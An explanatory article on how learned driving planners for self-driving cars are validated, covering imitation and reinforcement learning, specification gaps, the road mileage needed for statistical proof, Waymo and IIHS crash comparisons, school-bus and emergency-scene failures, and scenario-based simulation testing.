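# Validating learned driving decisions: expert judgement, simulation, road tests and automated methods

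## What a learned driving planner decides, and what validating it involves

Self-driving software turns sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers have traditionally split it into parts. Perception finds the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians around the car, prediction estimates where those road users will go, planning chooses the car's path and its next action, such as yielding, merging, overtaking or stopping, and control turns the path into steering and pedal commands. Programmers can write rules for the planning part, called the planner or decision module, but developers increasingly train a neural network on data to make its decisions. Validating a learned planner means gathering enough evidence that its choices will be acceptable on the roads and in the conditions where the car is meant to drive.

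A driving planner has to decide, for example, when to make an unprotected left turn. Where traffic keeps to the right, the car has to cross the path of oncoming vehicles without a left-turn signal of its own. *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (2019) treats the manoeuvre as a choice, repeated at every time step, between stopping to yield and turning. Shu, Yu and colleagues (2020) write in *Autonomous Driving at Intersections* that the manoeuvre is difficult because the oncoming drivers' intentions are unknown.

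*Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) considers a car that turns along a quarter circle with a radius of 9 metres at 4.5 metres per second. The turn is about 14 metres long and takes a little over three seconds, ignoring the start from rest. In that time, an oncoming car covers about 35 metres at 25 mph and about 56 metres at 40 mph, so a gap that is ample at the lower speed can lead to a collision at the higher one. The paper concludes that if something blocks the view of the oncoming lane, the turning car cannot guarantee its safety in the worst case, even with an evasive manoeuvre.

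On 3 June 2022, a driverless car from the robotaxi company Cruise began an unprotected left turn while an oncoming car was doing about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for right turns and buses. The software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard. The other car went straight on and hit the Cruise car's rear right side. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists this as the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns before a software update that July.

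### How a planner comes to turn or wait

A planner's inputs usually include the car's own speed and position, a map, a route instruction ("left at the next junction") and a description of other road users. Its output can be a steering and throttle command, but the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most research systems now output a path, which is a series of positions for the next few seconds. A path is easier to inspect because a program can compare it with the road edge, other vehicles and comfort limits before the car follows it.

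*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) names imitation learning and reinforcement learning as the two most prominent ways to train such systems. In imitation learning the material is recorded human driving. For each recorded situation $s_t$ the network $\pi_\theta$ produces a path, and training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to shrink the distance to the path $a_t$ that the human actually drove:

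$$L(\theta)=\sum_t \lVert \pi_\theta(s_t)-a_t \rVert^2$$

This simple recipe has known faults. With the same camera image, the car may need to turn left or go straight on depending on its route, so developers add the route command as an input. Minimising squared error also averages different behaviours. If half the recorded drivers waited for an oncoming car and half went, the planner learns a path in between, which at a junction means stopping halfway across. Guan and colleagues point out that waiting, creeping forward and going can all be valid at an unprotected turn. Newer planners therefore produce several candidate paths and give each a probability.

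The fault that matters most for validation is compounding error. The planner learns from recordings of situations that human drivers got into. If it swings slightly wide in a turn, it enters a situation that few recordings contain, its next output is worse, and the deviation grows. Developers reduce this problem by adding artificially disturbed recordings that can teach the network to recover from deviations. This helps, but a low error on recorded human driving still does not prove that the planner can drive.

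Reinforcement learning has no recording to copy. Designers write a reward $r_t$, for instance a small gain for progress and a large loss for a collision, and training searches, largely in simulation, for the behaviour with the highest expected total

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The balance is delicate: too heavy a collision penalty can produce a car that never turns, too light a one a car that takes gaps no passenger would accept. Imitation remains the dominant approach, according to Guan and colleagues, who see reinforcement learning less as a replacement than as a way to train interaction with other traffic and recovery from the planner's own errors.

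How much of this anyone can test separately depends on the architecture. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, describe the modular design as still predominant. Its fixed interfaces let engineers check each module against its own specification and replace one without re-examining the rest. A tester can hand a modular planner a perfect description of the scene, with an oncoming car 40 metres away at 25 mph, and see whether it turns. An end-to-end system, in the strict sense, is one learned model that goes from sensor data to a driving path. There the tester has to supply the images themselves, and after a bad turn it may be unclear whether the model missed the oncoming car or misjudged it. (Many authors use the term more loosely. Guan and colleagues apply it to any system whose training centres on the final driving task, including systems that keep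 inspectable intermediate outputs.)

Ullrich and colleagues argue that checking modules one at a time reaches its limits when the modules depend on each other. Prediction and planning increasingly do, because what the oncoming driver does depends partly on what the turning car does.

### Verification, validation and the missing specification

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it does what people need in real use. RoboticLab's *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy* makes the same distinction. Suppose the specification is "start the turn only if the oncoming car is at least five seconds away". Checking that the planner never starts with less is verification. Finding out whether five seconds is enough at night, in rain, or with a speeding driver in the bus lane is validation. Machine-learning researchers also use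 "validation" to mean measuring a model's error on data held back from training. *Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems* (Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues, 2021) rightly separates that sense from the validation of a whole system, since a planner with a low error on held-back recordings can still suffer from the compounding errors described above.

Conventional safety engineering relies heavily on specifications. In the V model, which Koopman and Wagner (2016) use in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, every level of specification, from the whole system down to a single module, has a matching test. They ask where the requirements for machine learning would fit in this model. Nobody wrote down the rule by which a trained network accepts a gap in traffic. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, explain that the design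 of a learned system determines how it learns but not what it will learn, so engineers cannot infer its properties from the design. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) explores a substitute that treats the test data as the requirements and the training data as the design. For the left turn, the requirement would then be a collection of recorded turns, which would not specify how to handle any junction or reckless driver missing from it.

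Partial specifications do exist. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026), by three engineers at Torc Robotics, lists 21 driving behaviours, which it labels illustrative. In that list, an unprotected left turn may begin when the signal permits it, the time to collision with the oncoming vehicle is at least a threshold $\tau$, and no pedestrian or cyclist is in the crosswalk. The turn ends with the car centred in its new lane and clear of the junction and crosswalk. A program could check all of these conditions, but the value of $\tau$ still has to be chosen, and it has to be higher in poor visibility. Shinde and colleagues write that courtesy and predictability towards other drivers are harder to specify formally, and at a junction without signals the whole negotiation depends on such norms.

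Shinde and colleagues also distinguish what a car must do from the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which developers intend the system to drive. After its 2022 crash, Cruise reduced the ODD by confining its cars to a smaller area, and it switched off unprotected left turns until the new software was ready. Both measures reduced the chance of a bad turn without improving the planner's decisions.

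Because of the gap in the specification, every test raises the question of what counts as a pass. Software testers call whatever decides this the test oracle, which can be a person, a rule or another model. The oracle is trivial for a routine that sorts numbers, but Myllyaho and colleagues note that for a car on a journey, most inputs have several acceptable outputs and several unacceptable ones, possibly with nothing to indicate the best.

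### Four steps, and who carries them out

The work of validation divides into four steps: choosing the tests, running them, judging the behaviour, and deciding that the evidence suffices.

To test the left turn, a safety engineer with the Cruise crash in mind could write a scenario (a described sequence of events in traffic) with a speeding car in the bus lane. A program could also generate thousands of variants by combining different speeds, distances, weather and light.

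A planner can be tested on recordings, in simulation, on a closed track or on public roads, and the test can be open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test feeds the planner a recording and compares its output with what the human driver did. If the planner would have turned two seconds earlier, the oncoming car still carries on as filmed, so the test cannot show whether its driver would have had to brake. In a closed-loop test, the planner's output moves the car and changes what happens next. Guan and colleagues judge that open-loop scores take little computing and are repeatable but cannot measure recovery from the planner's own mistakes; closed-loop simulation can measure it, but needs more computing and differs from the road. Some benchmarks take a middle course and use real sensor recordings in which the other road users do not react. That seems a poor fit for an unprotected turn, where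 much depends on how the oncoming driver reacts.

Judging a driving decision is hard even after a real collision. The Cruise car failed under a rule that counts any contact as a failure, but the police report named the other driver as the party most at fault. Cruise held that its software had chosen the less dangerous of two risks at that moment, and also determined that the updated software would have taken a different path and avoided the crash. These verdicts are compatible, but a test oracle needs a single criterion for whether the software passed.

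Deciding whether the evidence is sufficient requires an acceptance criterion, a condition set before the results come in. One such incident in 123,560 turns can't be judged good or bad until someone has decided what rate is tolerable. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the first global rules for driverless systems, which a UN vehicle-standards forum approved in June 2026, require performance at least equal to that of a competent human driver and evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world trials. The co-chair of the working group described the drafts as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service, according to a session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably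 safe for a stated use, and someone still has to judge whether it is convincing.

A validation method is automated, or non-human, to the extent that a program chooses the test, judges the result or proves a property. The four steps show why it is a mistake to group simulation and road tests with expert judgement, and apart from automated methods. Both are ways of running tests, and either people or programs can choose the tests and judge the results. Among the studies that Myllyaho and colleagues collected, one rebuilt real traffic situations in a simulator, replaced one vehicle with a virtual self-driving car, and had the simulator report every breach of declared safety constraints. Others had the simulator derive the situations from a set of constraints, and at least one also used tests that people had designed by hand. In a road test, a safety driver may note an awkward turn, or a program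 may flag it in the log afterwards.

### An earlier classification

The review by Myllyaho and colleagues is a common starting point for counting validation methods, and it sorts them differently. Myllyaho and colleagues drew their categories from the papers they reviewed. In searches between November 2019 and March 2020, they found 1,164 papers on AI systems of all kinds and kept 90 that validated a practical system in a realistic setting. Ten of the 90 were about cars.

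| Category | Papers | On cars | Closest of the four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial: the full system in its real or a replicated environment | 55 | 5 | Running |
| Simulation | 31 | 7 | Running |
| Model-centred: the AI model alone, often on held-back data | 15 | 1 | Running, with a fixed score as the judge |
| Expert opinion | 3 | 0 | Judging, sometimes setting the criterion |

Thirteen papers combined methods, always with a trial among them, so the counts add up to more than 90. (The running text gives one more than the table for model-centred validation and for simulation of cars.)

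The last row covers only specialists from outside the development team, so it doesn't show that experts hardly matter. In one case, fire officers looked at example scenarios for an emergency-planning tool and told its developers which delays were tolerable and that lower accuracy would be acceptable, in effect setting an acceptance criterion. The count leaves out the engineers who picked the scenarios for 55 trials and watched the outcome, as well as the programs that chose or judged tests inside the 31 simulation papers. The figures therefore don't show how common automated methods are. Myllyaho and colleagues also warn against reading them as a picture of industry; only three of the 90 papers described a system in active industrial use.

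*Verification and Validation Methods for Decision-Making and Planning of Automated Vehicles* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a review that deals more closely with the planner, groups methods by technique instead: scenario-based testing, fault injection (planting errors in the system to see how it responds) and formal verification. Formal verification has no step of running tests, because a mathematical proof covers every case within its assumptions. People still choose the property to prove, and a proof that the car never starts its left turn with a gap of less than five seconds does not show that five seconds is the right minimum.

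## How much road driving would prove a planner safe

The most direct way to show that a planner is safe is to let it drive and count what goes wrong. The acceptance criterion is a maximum rate, such as deaths per mile, and a short calculation converts it into the number of miles the vehicle must drive. The count covers the whole vehicle, so it doesn't separate the planner's errors from those of perception.

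### From a target rate to a number of miles

Suppose that fatal crashes happen at a constant rate of $r$ per mile, independently of one another. The probability of driving $n$ miles without one is then $e^{-rn}$. A car exactly as dangerous as the target allows could still have a long clean record by luck. The usual standard asks for enough miles that such luck would occur only 5 percent of the time:

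$$e^{-rn}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{-\ln(0.05)}{r}\approx\frac{3.0}{r}$$

*Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, sets the target at the 2013 American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. With $r = 1.09\times10^{-8}$, the formula gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

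One death during the test lengthens it but does not show that the car has missed the target. The probability of at most one death is $e^{-rn}(1+rn)$, which falls to 5 percent when $rn$ is about 4.74, or after about 435 million miles. With two deaths, the required distance rises to about 578 million miles.

Safe cars would also often fail this test. A car with half the human death rate has a 22 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a car with a tenth of the human rate has a 74 percent chance. A death early in the programme is therefore weak evidence that a car is less safe than a human driver.

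Most developers want to claim more than parity. To show that a car with true rate $\lambda_1$ is better than human drivers with rate $\lambda_0$, Kalra and Paddock use

$$n=\lambda_1\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2$$

where $z_{1-\alpha}=1.645$ limits the risk of announcing an improvement that isn't there to 5 percent, and $z_{1-\beta}=0.842$ limits the risk of overlooking a real one to 20 percent. If the car's death rate is 20 percent below the human one, the answer is about 11 billion miles, or more than 500 years for the same 100 cars. A tester who accepts an even chance of overlooking the improvement can drop the second term and stop at 5 billion. The gap between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so small improvements are very expensive to prove: for one of 5 percent the figure is 215 billion miles.

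Injuries and crashes are more frequent than deaths and need far fewer miles, as Kalra and Paddock's results for all three show:

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it is near this | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
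| Rate 20% lower than this (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock consider these figures optimistic because they are based on a known, constant human rate. But people fail to report many crashes, and the American death rate had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove safety by road driving before release. The fleet of 100 cars they assumed was larger than any they knew of at the time. Some fleets are now much larger, but they gather their miles after release.

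### What a software update does to earlier miles

The formula assumes a single system with a fixed crash rate, but developers keep changing the system. For example, Cruise's record of one crash in about 123,560 driverless left turns described the planner before its July 2022 update. To show with 95 percent confidence that the updated planner crashed no more often, Cruise would have needed about 370,000 such turns without a crash.

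Discarding all earlier miles after every update is too strict if the update changes little. Engineers could keep the old evidence for behaviours the update doesn't affect, but with a learned planner they have trouble showing which behaviours those are. Retraining adjusts parameters throughout the network, so a planner that gets better at left turns may get worse around cyclists.

The robotaxi company Waymo pools the driverless miles from all its software and hardware releases, because splitting them by release would leave too few for firm conclusions. The pooled record is therefore an average over many versions. Waymo assesses the safety of each new release separately, by testing it against acceptance criteria before deployment. Its published total grew by about 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, even Waymo's fleet would need about 16 months on one unchanged release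 to cover 275 million miles.

### Prior confidence, minor crashes and near misses

Developers already have some confidence in a car before they test it on the road. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers from one of the researchers who reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem, proposes asking how much the driving adds to that confidence. This can be calculated with Bayes' rule. As a crude example, suppose a car has either half or twice the rate of deaths per mile of human drivers. The safer car would have a 58 percent chance of covering 100 million miles without a death and the more dangerous one an 11 percent chance, so a clean record multiplies the odds that the car is the safer one by about five. Engineers who were 90 percent sure beforehand that they had the safer car would become 98 percent sure, while those who were 50 percent sure would become only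 84 percent sure.

According to the message, the full analysis also shows that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it. The initial 90 percent confidence has to come from design reviews, simulation and track tests, and a person has to judge how much confidence those justify.

Another way to reduce the miles needed is to count something more common than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the RAND report on the same mailing list, Bishop (2016) argues for counting crashes, because seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal and driverless cars will still have them. He estimates from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each. This is a strong practical argument, and the published fleet comparisons also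 count crashes and injuries. But it supports a claim about deaths only if the machine's crashes are fatal about as often as human ones. On Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers have roughly 174 reported crashes for every death. A planner that avoids minor collisions but still makes rare high-speed errors would have a better crash rate but far fewer crashes for each death.

Near misses, such as moments when a collision is only a second away, are even more common. Engineers can use them to find a dangerous habit within weeks and to compare two versions of a planner on the same roads. Estimating a crash rate from near misses requires knowing how the two are related, and for human drivers that relation depends on distraction and reaction times. Some near misses may also go unrecorded, because a car logs them from its own sensor data and may miss, for example, a pedestrian it never detected.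 Methods that use simulation to estimate rare failure rates faster similarly require knowing how simulated failures relate to failures on the road.

### From a safety driver to an empty seat

A road-test programme typically begins after simulation and track tests, on a limited set of public roads, with a trained safety driver who can take over. When the driver takes over, engineers replay the event and estimate what the car would have done alone. They correct the software, repeat the tests, and gradually add roads, hours and weather. Later the company removes the driver, first in a small area and then in a larger one, and keeps remote staff who can advise the car on request.

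Crash counts from the first stage measure the car and the safety driver together. A planner that pulls out in front of oncoming traffic once a day may have no crashes if the driver is alert. Attention therefore shifted to disengagements, the moments when the automation hands over control or the safety driver takes it. California's testing rules required companies to report their disengagements and autonomous miles every year, but dividing one by the other may not be a reliable way to rank the companies.

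Takeover counts are a misleading measure of safety for several reasons. They give a takeover before a certain collision the same weight as one made out of caution. They depend on where the car drove, so a company can improve its figure by moving tests from a city centre to quiet suburbs. They also depend on the safety driver, so a careful programme that tells its drivers to intervene early can look worse than a dangerous one whose drivers trust the car too much. The counts also omit mistakes that the driver doesn't notice. Replaying each takeover to see whether a crash would have followed is more informative, but at a left turn the result depends on how the simulated oncoming driver brakes.

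Driverless miles don't have this problem, but a company has very few of them when it needs them most. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo drove 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020, the year it opened its public service there. At the human crash rate in the RAND report, that distance would produce about 0.14 reported crashes, so driving it without a crash is almost no evidence of safety. By 2024 the yearly figure for Phoenix was 20.9 million miles. San Francisco's rose from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024. In each city, Waymo had to base its decision to remove the driver on other evidence, because the crash statistics came afterwards.

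### What Waymo's fleet shows

Waymo's figures, which it updated in September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, Waymo reports the following reductions:

| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
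| Any reported injury | 82% | 841 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% | 56 |

The total is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but it doesn't meet that test's conditions. The test requires one unchanged system to drive that distance without a death, and it uses a national rate that includes motorways and country roads. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets and combines results from different releases of its system. The company reports no separate result for deaths because it has too few miles for statistical significance.

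Much of the work in comparing robotaxis with human drivers goes into estimating the human crash rate. Until June 2025, NHTSA's Standing General Order required robotaxi operators to report even minor contact. The thresholds are now closer to those for police reports, but people still leave about a third of injury crashes unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It also weights the rate towards the districts where its cars drive most, and counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Compared with the first rate, a robotaxi fleet would look almost twice as bad as it is. RAND's rate of 190 per 100 million miles appears to count crashes rather than vehicles, so the mileages RAND derives from it are probably too long for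 a single fleet. Waymo does not correct for time of day because the mileage data is lacking. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and distracted ones, so the result does not show that the car is safer than a sober, attentive driver.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison, in which Teoh and colleagues also give the early mileages. They took all companies' reports to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these because the car was off the public road, a person was driving, or no real crash had happened. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each event to the police. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the incidents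 on which no two did. They judged that only 22 percent would have been reported, including those they marked "maybe".

Of those crashes, 64 involved a Waymo car without a driver. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the distance as about 50 million miles, which makes 1.28 crashes per million miles. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, reports that rate alongside 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate is 68 percent lower, which is the figure in the headlines. Chance variation in a count of 64 could alone put the reduction anywhere from about 60 to 76 percent. The researchers' reading of the reports is subjective, but even if they had overlooked as many reportable Waymo crashes as they found, the rate would still be 37 percent below the human one.

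The results differed widely between cities. IIHS found 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. For San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. The two studies count different events over different years, but the choice of human drivers for comparison probably also matters. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area without weighting it towards the dense districts, and included all vehicle types and times of day. The two studies found similar overall reductions in injury crashes, 81 and 82 percent. This agreement is more reassuring about the methods than about the data, because both studies use Waymo's crash reports and mileage.

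No similar result exists for the other companies in the IIHS data because they don't publish their driverless mileage, and federal rules don't require them to. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every report by hand will become impractical as the fleets grow.

Waymo's figures can be used to test Bishop's proposal to count lesser crashes. They imply about 183 injury crashes, of which about three, or roughly one in 60, were serious or fatal. For the human drivers in the comparison, the proportion was about one in 18. The mix of crash types also differed. Injury crashes at intersections were down by 96 percent, but rear-end ones by only 48 percent, and IIHS found that other drivers still ran into the back of Waymo cars at 60 percent of the human rate. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about three times as many serious or fatal crashes as occurred. Three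 events are too few to support a firm conclusion, however, and the same method could underestimate serious crashes for another company's planner.

### Failures without a crash

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state highway safety offices, said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that the IIHS study shows why people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles, not by one viral video. That is sound advice for crashes, but a planner can repeatedly do something dangerous and illegal without hitting anyone, and crash data will not include it.

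American drivers must stop when a school bus with flashing red lights is picking up or dropping off children. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to do so properly. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo found its cars might slow or stop for the bus at first and then drive on. Waymo changed the software on 17 November and said it believed its cars were now better at this than human drivers. The school district in Austin had already counted five violations after Waymo assured it in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. In December Waymo issued a formal software recall of 3,067 vehicles.

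The violations continued. Education Week (2026) reports that the district had documented 23 by late January, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another on 25 March. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving at the start and end of the school day, which would have restricted the operational design domain, as Cruise did in 2022. Waymo declined to suspend service when it announced the recall.

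One case shows that safety on the road depends on much more than the planner. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB account, describes an empty Waymo car that approached a stopped bus on 12 January and was the first vehicle to stop. The car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. The software was right to stop at first, but the assistant, whose job was to help with hard cases, gave it the wrong answer. A test of the planner with a perfect description of the scene would have missed this failure.

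Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers around stopped school buses may be true. According to Austin officials cited by School Bus Fleet, people commit the vast majority of the thousands of violations the district has reported, but people also drive far more miles in Austin than Waymo does. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses each group met. Mileage is a poor substitute because a robotaxi can drive for days without meeting one.

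Emergency scenes present the same difficulty. In a letter to driverless-car developers on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) described a clear pattern, over several months, of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called this a functional insufficiency and said such scenes were not rare edge cases. A patient can die because a car blocked an ambulance, even if the car hit no one, and neither Waymo's comparison nor the IIHS study would record that death.

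NHTSA's letter did not name a company or give the number of incidents, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. The zero-event formula works for encounters as well as miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car mishandles at most one emergency scene in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 scenes in a row without a failure. The developer has to restart the count after an update that changes how the car responds to flashing lights.

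## Testing in scenarios: simulation and the test track

A developer who needs 3,000 emergency scenes after a software update can't wait for them to occur in traffic, so in scenario-based testing, engineers create them. They describe a situation, vary its details, run the driving software through the variants in simulation, and repeat some of them with a real car on a closed track. They also skip uneventful driving. *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues, 2020) notes that nothing significant happens during much of a typical motorway journey, and that a scenario usually lasts about ten seconds.

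### From a description to one test

Engineers collect scenarios from crash records, fleet logs, regulations and experts, all of which have gaps. Crash records mostly describe human mistakes, such as falling asleep, and contain few mistakes of the kind a planner makes. Fleet logs contain a lot of ordinary traffic but few of the most dangerous moments. Regulations offer a concrete starting point. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) reports that a car manufacturer derived scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system from a UN regulation. But Riedmaier and colleagues warn against relying on a small set of standard tests, because developers would then optimise the car for those tests. Experts can add situations that nobody has recorded, but they may not think of all of them.

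Programs already generate many of the test cases used in research. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. Of these, 157 generated at least some of their test cases in simulation, 73 reconstructed cases from real data, and 37 used manual or predefined ones.

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, named three levels of scenario that are now in common use. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, which experts can discuss when they analyse hazards. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and a range for each. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter, so that a machine can run it and repeat it exactly.

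Take a cut-in, in which another vehicle moves into the lane just in front of the automated car. The functional scenario might read: "On a two-lane motorway, a slower car moves from the next lane into the gap ahead of the automated car." The other two levels could look like this, with illustrative values:

| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 20–35 m/s | 30 m/s (67 mph) |
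| Speed of the other car | 15–30 m/s | 20 m/s (45 mph) |
| Gap when the other car enters the lane | 5–60 m | 15 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 2–6 s | 3 s |
| Braking that the road surface allows | 3–9 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

A full description of a scenario needs many more parameters. Riedmaier and colleagues use a model that sorts them into five layers: the road, infrastructure such as signs, temporary changes such as roadworks, objects including other vehicles, and the environment, such as the weather. Two standard file formats, OpenDRIVE for the road and OpenSCENARIO for the movements, let engineers run the same scenario in different simulators. The parameter values must also be consistent with each other, so a program that picks them must reject combinations in which, for example, a car changes lanes through a crash barrier.

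Engineers can also work in the opposite direction, from concrete scenarios to logical ones. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how to find concrete scenarios in the recording of a test drive and assign each one to a logical scenario whose ranges contain its values. If a recorded cut-in fits no existing range, the engineers set the range too narrowly.

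A scenario becomes a test case when someone adds pass and fail criteria, as *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) explains. According to Menzel and colleagues, the car industry's functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, requires a test case to include the preconditions, the input data over time, and the expected behaviour with its acceptable variations.

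For the cut-in, the simplest criterion is that the cars don't touch. Suppose the automated car starts braking $\tau$ seconds after the other car enters its lane and then slows at a constant rate $a$, while the other car keeps its speed. If $\Delta v$ is the difference in speed, the automated car needs a gap of at least

$$d_{\min}=\Delta v\,\tau+\frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2a}$$

The first term is the distance the car gains on the other car before braking, and the second is the distance it gains while braking to the same speed. With a speed difference of 10 m/s, a delay of half a second and braking of 6 m/s², the minimum is 13.3 metres. The concrete scenario provides 15 metres, so the car passes the test with 1.7 metres to spare. The same run would fail a stricter criterion, such as keeping at least one second behind the other car.

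### Ten billion cut-ins

The table has five parameters, and engineers could add five more: road curvature, rain, light, a truck that hides the other car and a vehicle close behind. Trying ten values for each of the ten parameters would give $10^{10}$ concrete scenarios. At ten seconds each, they would take $10^{11}$ seconds, or about 3,170 years, of simulated driving. Ten thousand simulators running in real time would need about 116 days to test one manoeuvre with one version of the software.

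Some of these tests are pointless and can be left out, such as Riedmaier and colleagues' example of cut-ins with a large gap and a faster car in front. Menzel and colleagues mention established ways to reduce the number of remaining tests, such as grouping values that should lead to the same behaviour and testing one from each group, or concentrating on the edges of the ranges. Grouping is risky with a learned planner because the network may respond differently to a gap of 15 metres than to one of 16.

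Engineers can also test every pair of values instead of every full combination. For ten parameters with ten values each, about 120 well-chosen tests contain every possible pair, which takes twenty minutes of simulated driving instead of 3,170 years. But whether the cars collide in the cut-in depends on both speeds, the gap and the braking together, so a set that contains every pair can easily miss the combination of four values that causes the crash. Search programs deal with this by using the result of each run to choose the next.

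### Coverage without a crash rate

Once engineers have chosen a set of tests, they need to know how much it leaves out. ISO 34505, part of *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, deals with coverage of requirements, the operational domain and test criteria. For the cut-in, requirement coverage would show whether at least one test checks the safe-distance rule. Coverage of the operational domain would show whether the tests include night, rain and every type of road the car is meant to drive on. Both are good for finding omissions, such as a lack of tests in rain.

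Coverage of parameter values is harder to interpret because it depends on how finely engineers divide the ranges. One million different cut-ins cover 0.01 percent of the combinations if each of the ten parameters has ten values, but can cover about 10 percent if each has five. Menzel and colleagues concede that there is still no method for determining meaningful coverage when values are picked systematically.

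Coverage evidence may soon be a legal requirement. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* interprets UN Regulation No. 185, part of the global rules of June 2026, as requiring such evidence from January 2027. Foretellix sells coverage tools, so it has a commercial interest in that interpretation.

Even complete coverage would not produce a crash rate. The rate depends on how often each kind of scenario occurs per mile, $f_i$, and on the probability $p_i$ that the car crashes in it:

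$$\text{crashes per mile}=\sum_i f_i\,p_i$$

Scenario tests can estimate $p_i$, but $f_i$ has to come from another source. Suppose a planner crashes in half of all very tight cut-ins. Its test results and coverage will be the same however often it meets such cut-ins on the road, but its crash rate will depend on that frequency. If it meets one every 10,000 miles, it will have a crash of this kind every 20,000 miles, which is about 26 times the human rate for reported crashes of all kinds, based on Kalra and Paddock's figures. If it meets one every million miles, these crashes will occur at about a quarter of that human rate.

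Fleet logs can supply the frequencies of common scenarios. Rare ones require very long logs, just as they require very long road tests, because a million miles of logs would contain about one such cut-in. The frequency also depends on the planner. Drivers cut in more often when a car leaves a large gap ahead, so engineers can't simply use the frequency from logs of human driving. Riedmaier and colleagues call the step from single scenarios to overall safety one of the key challenges of the method.

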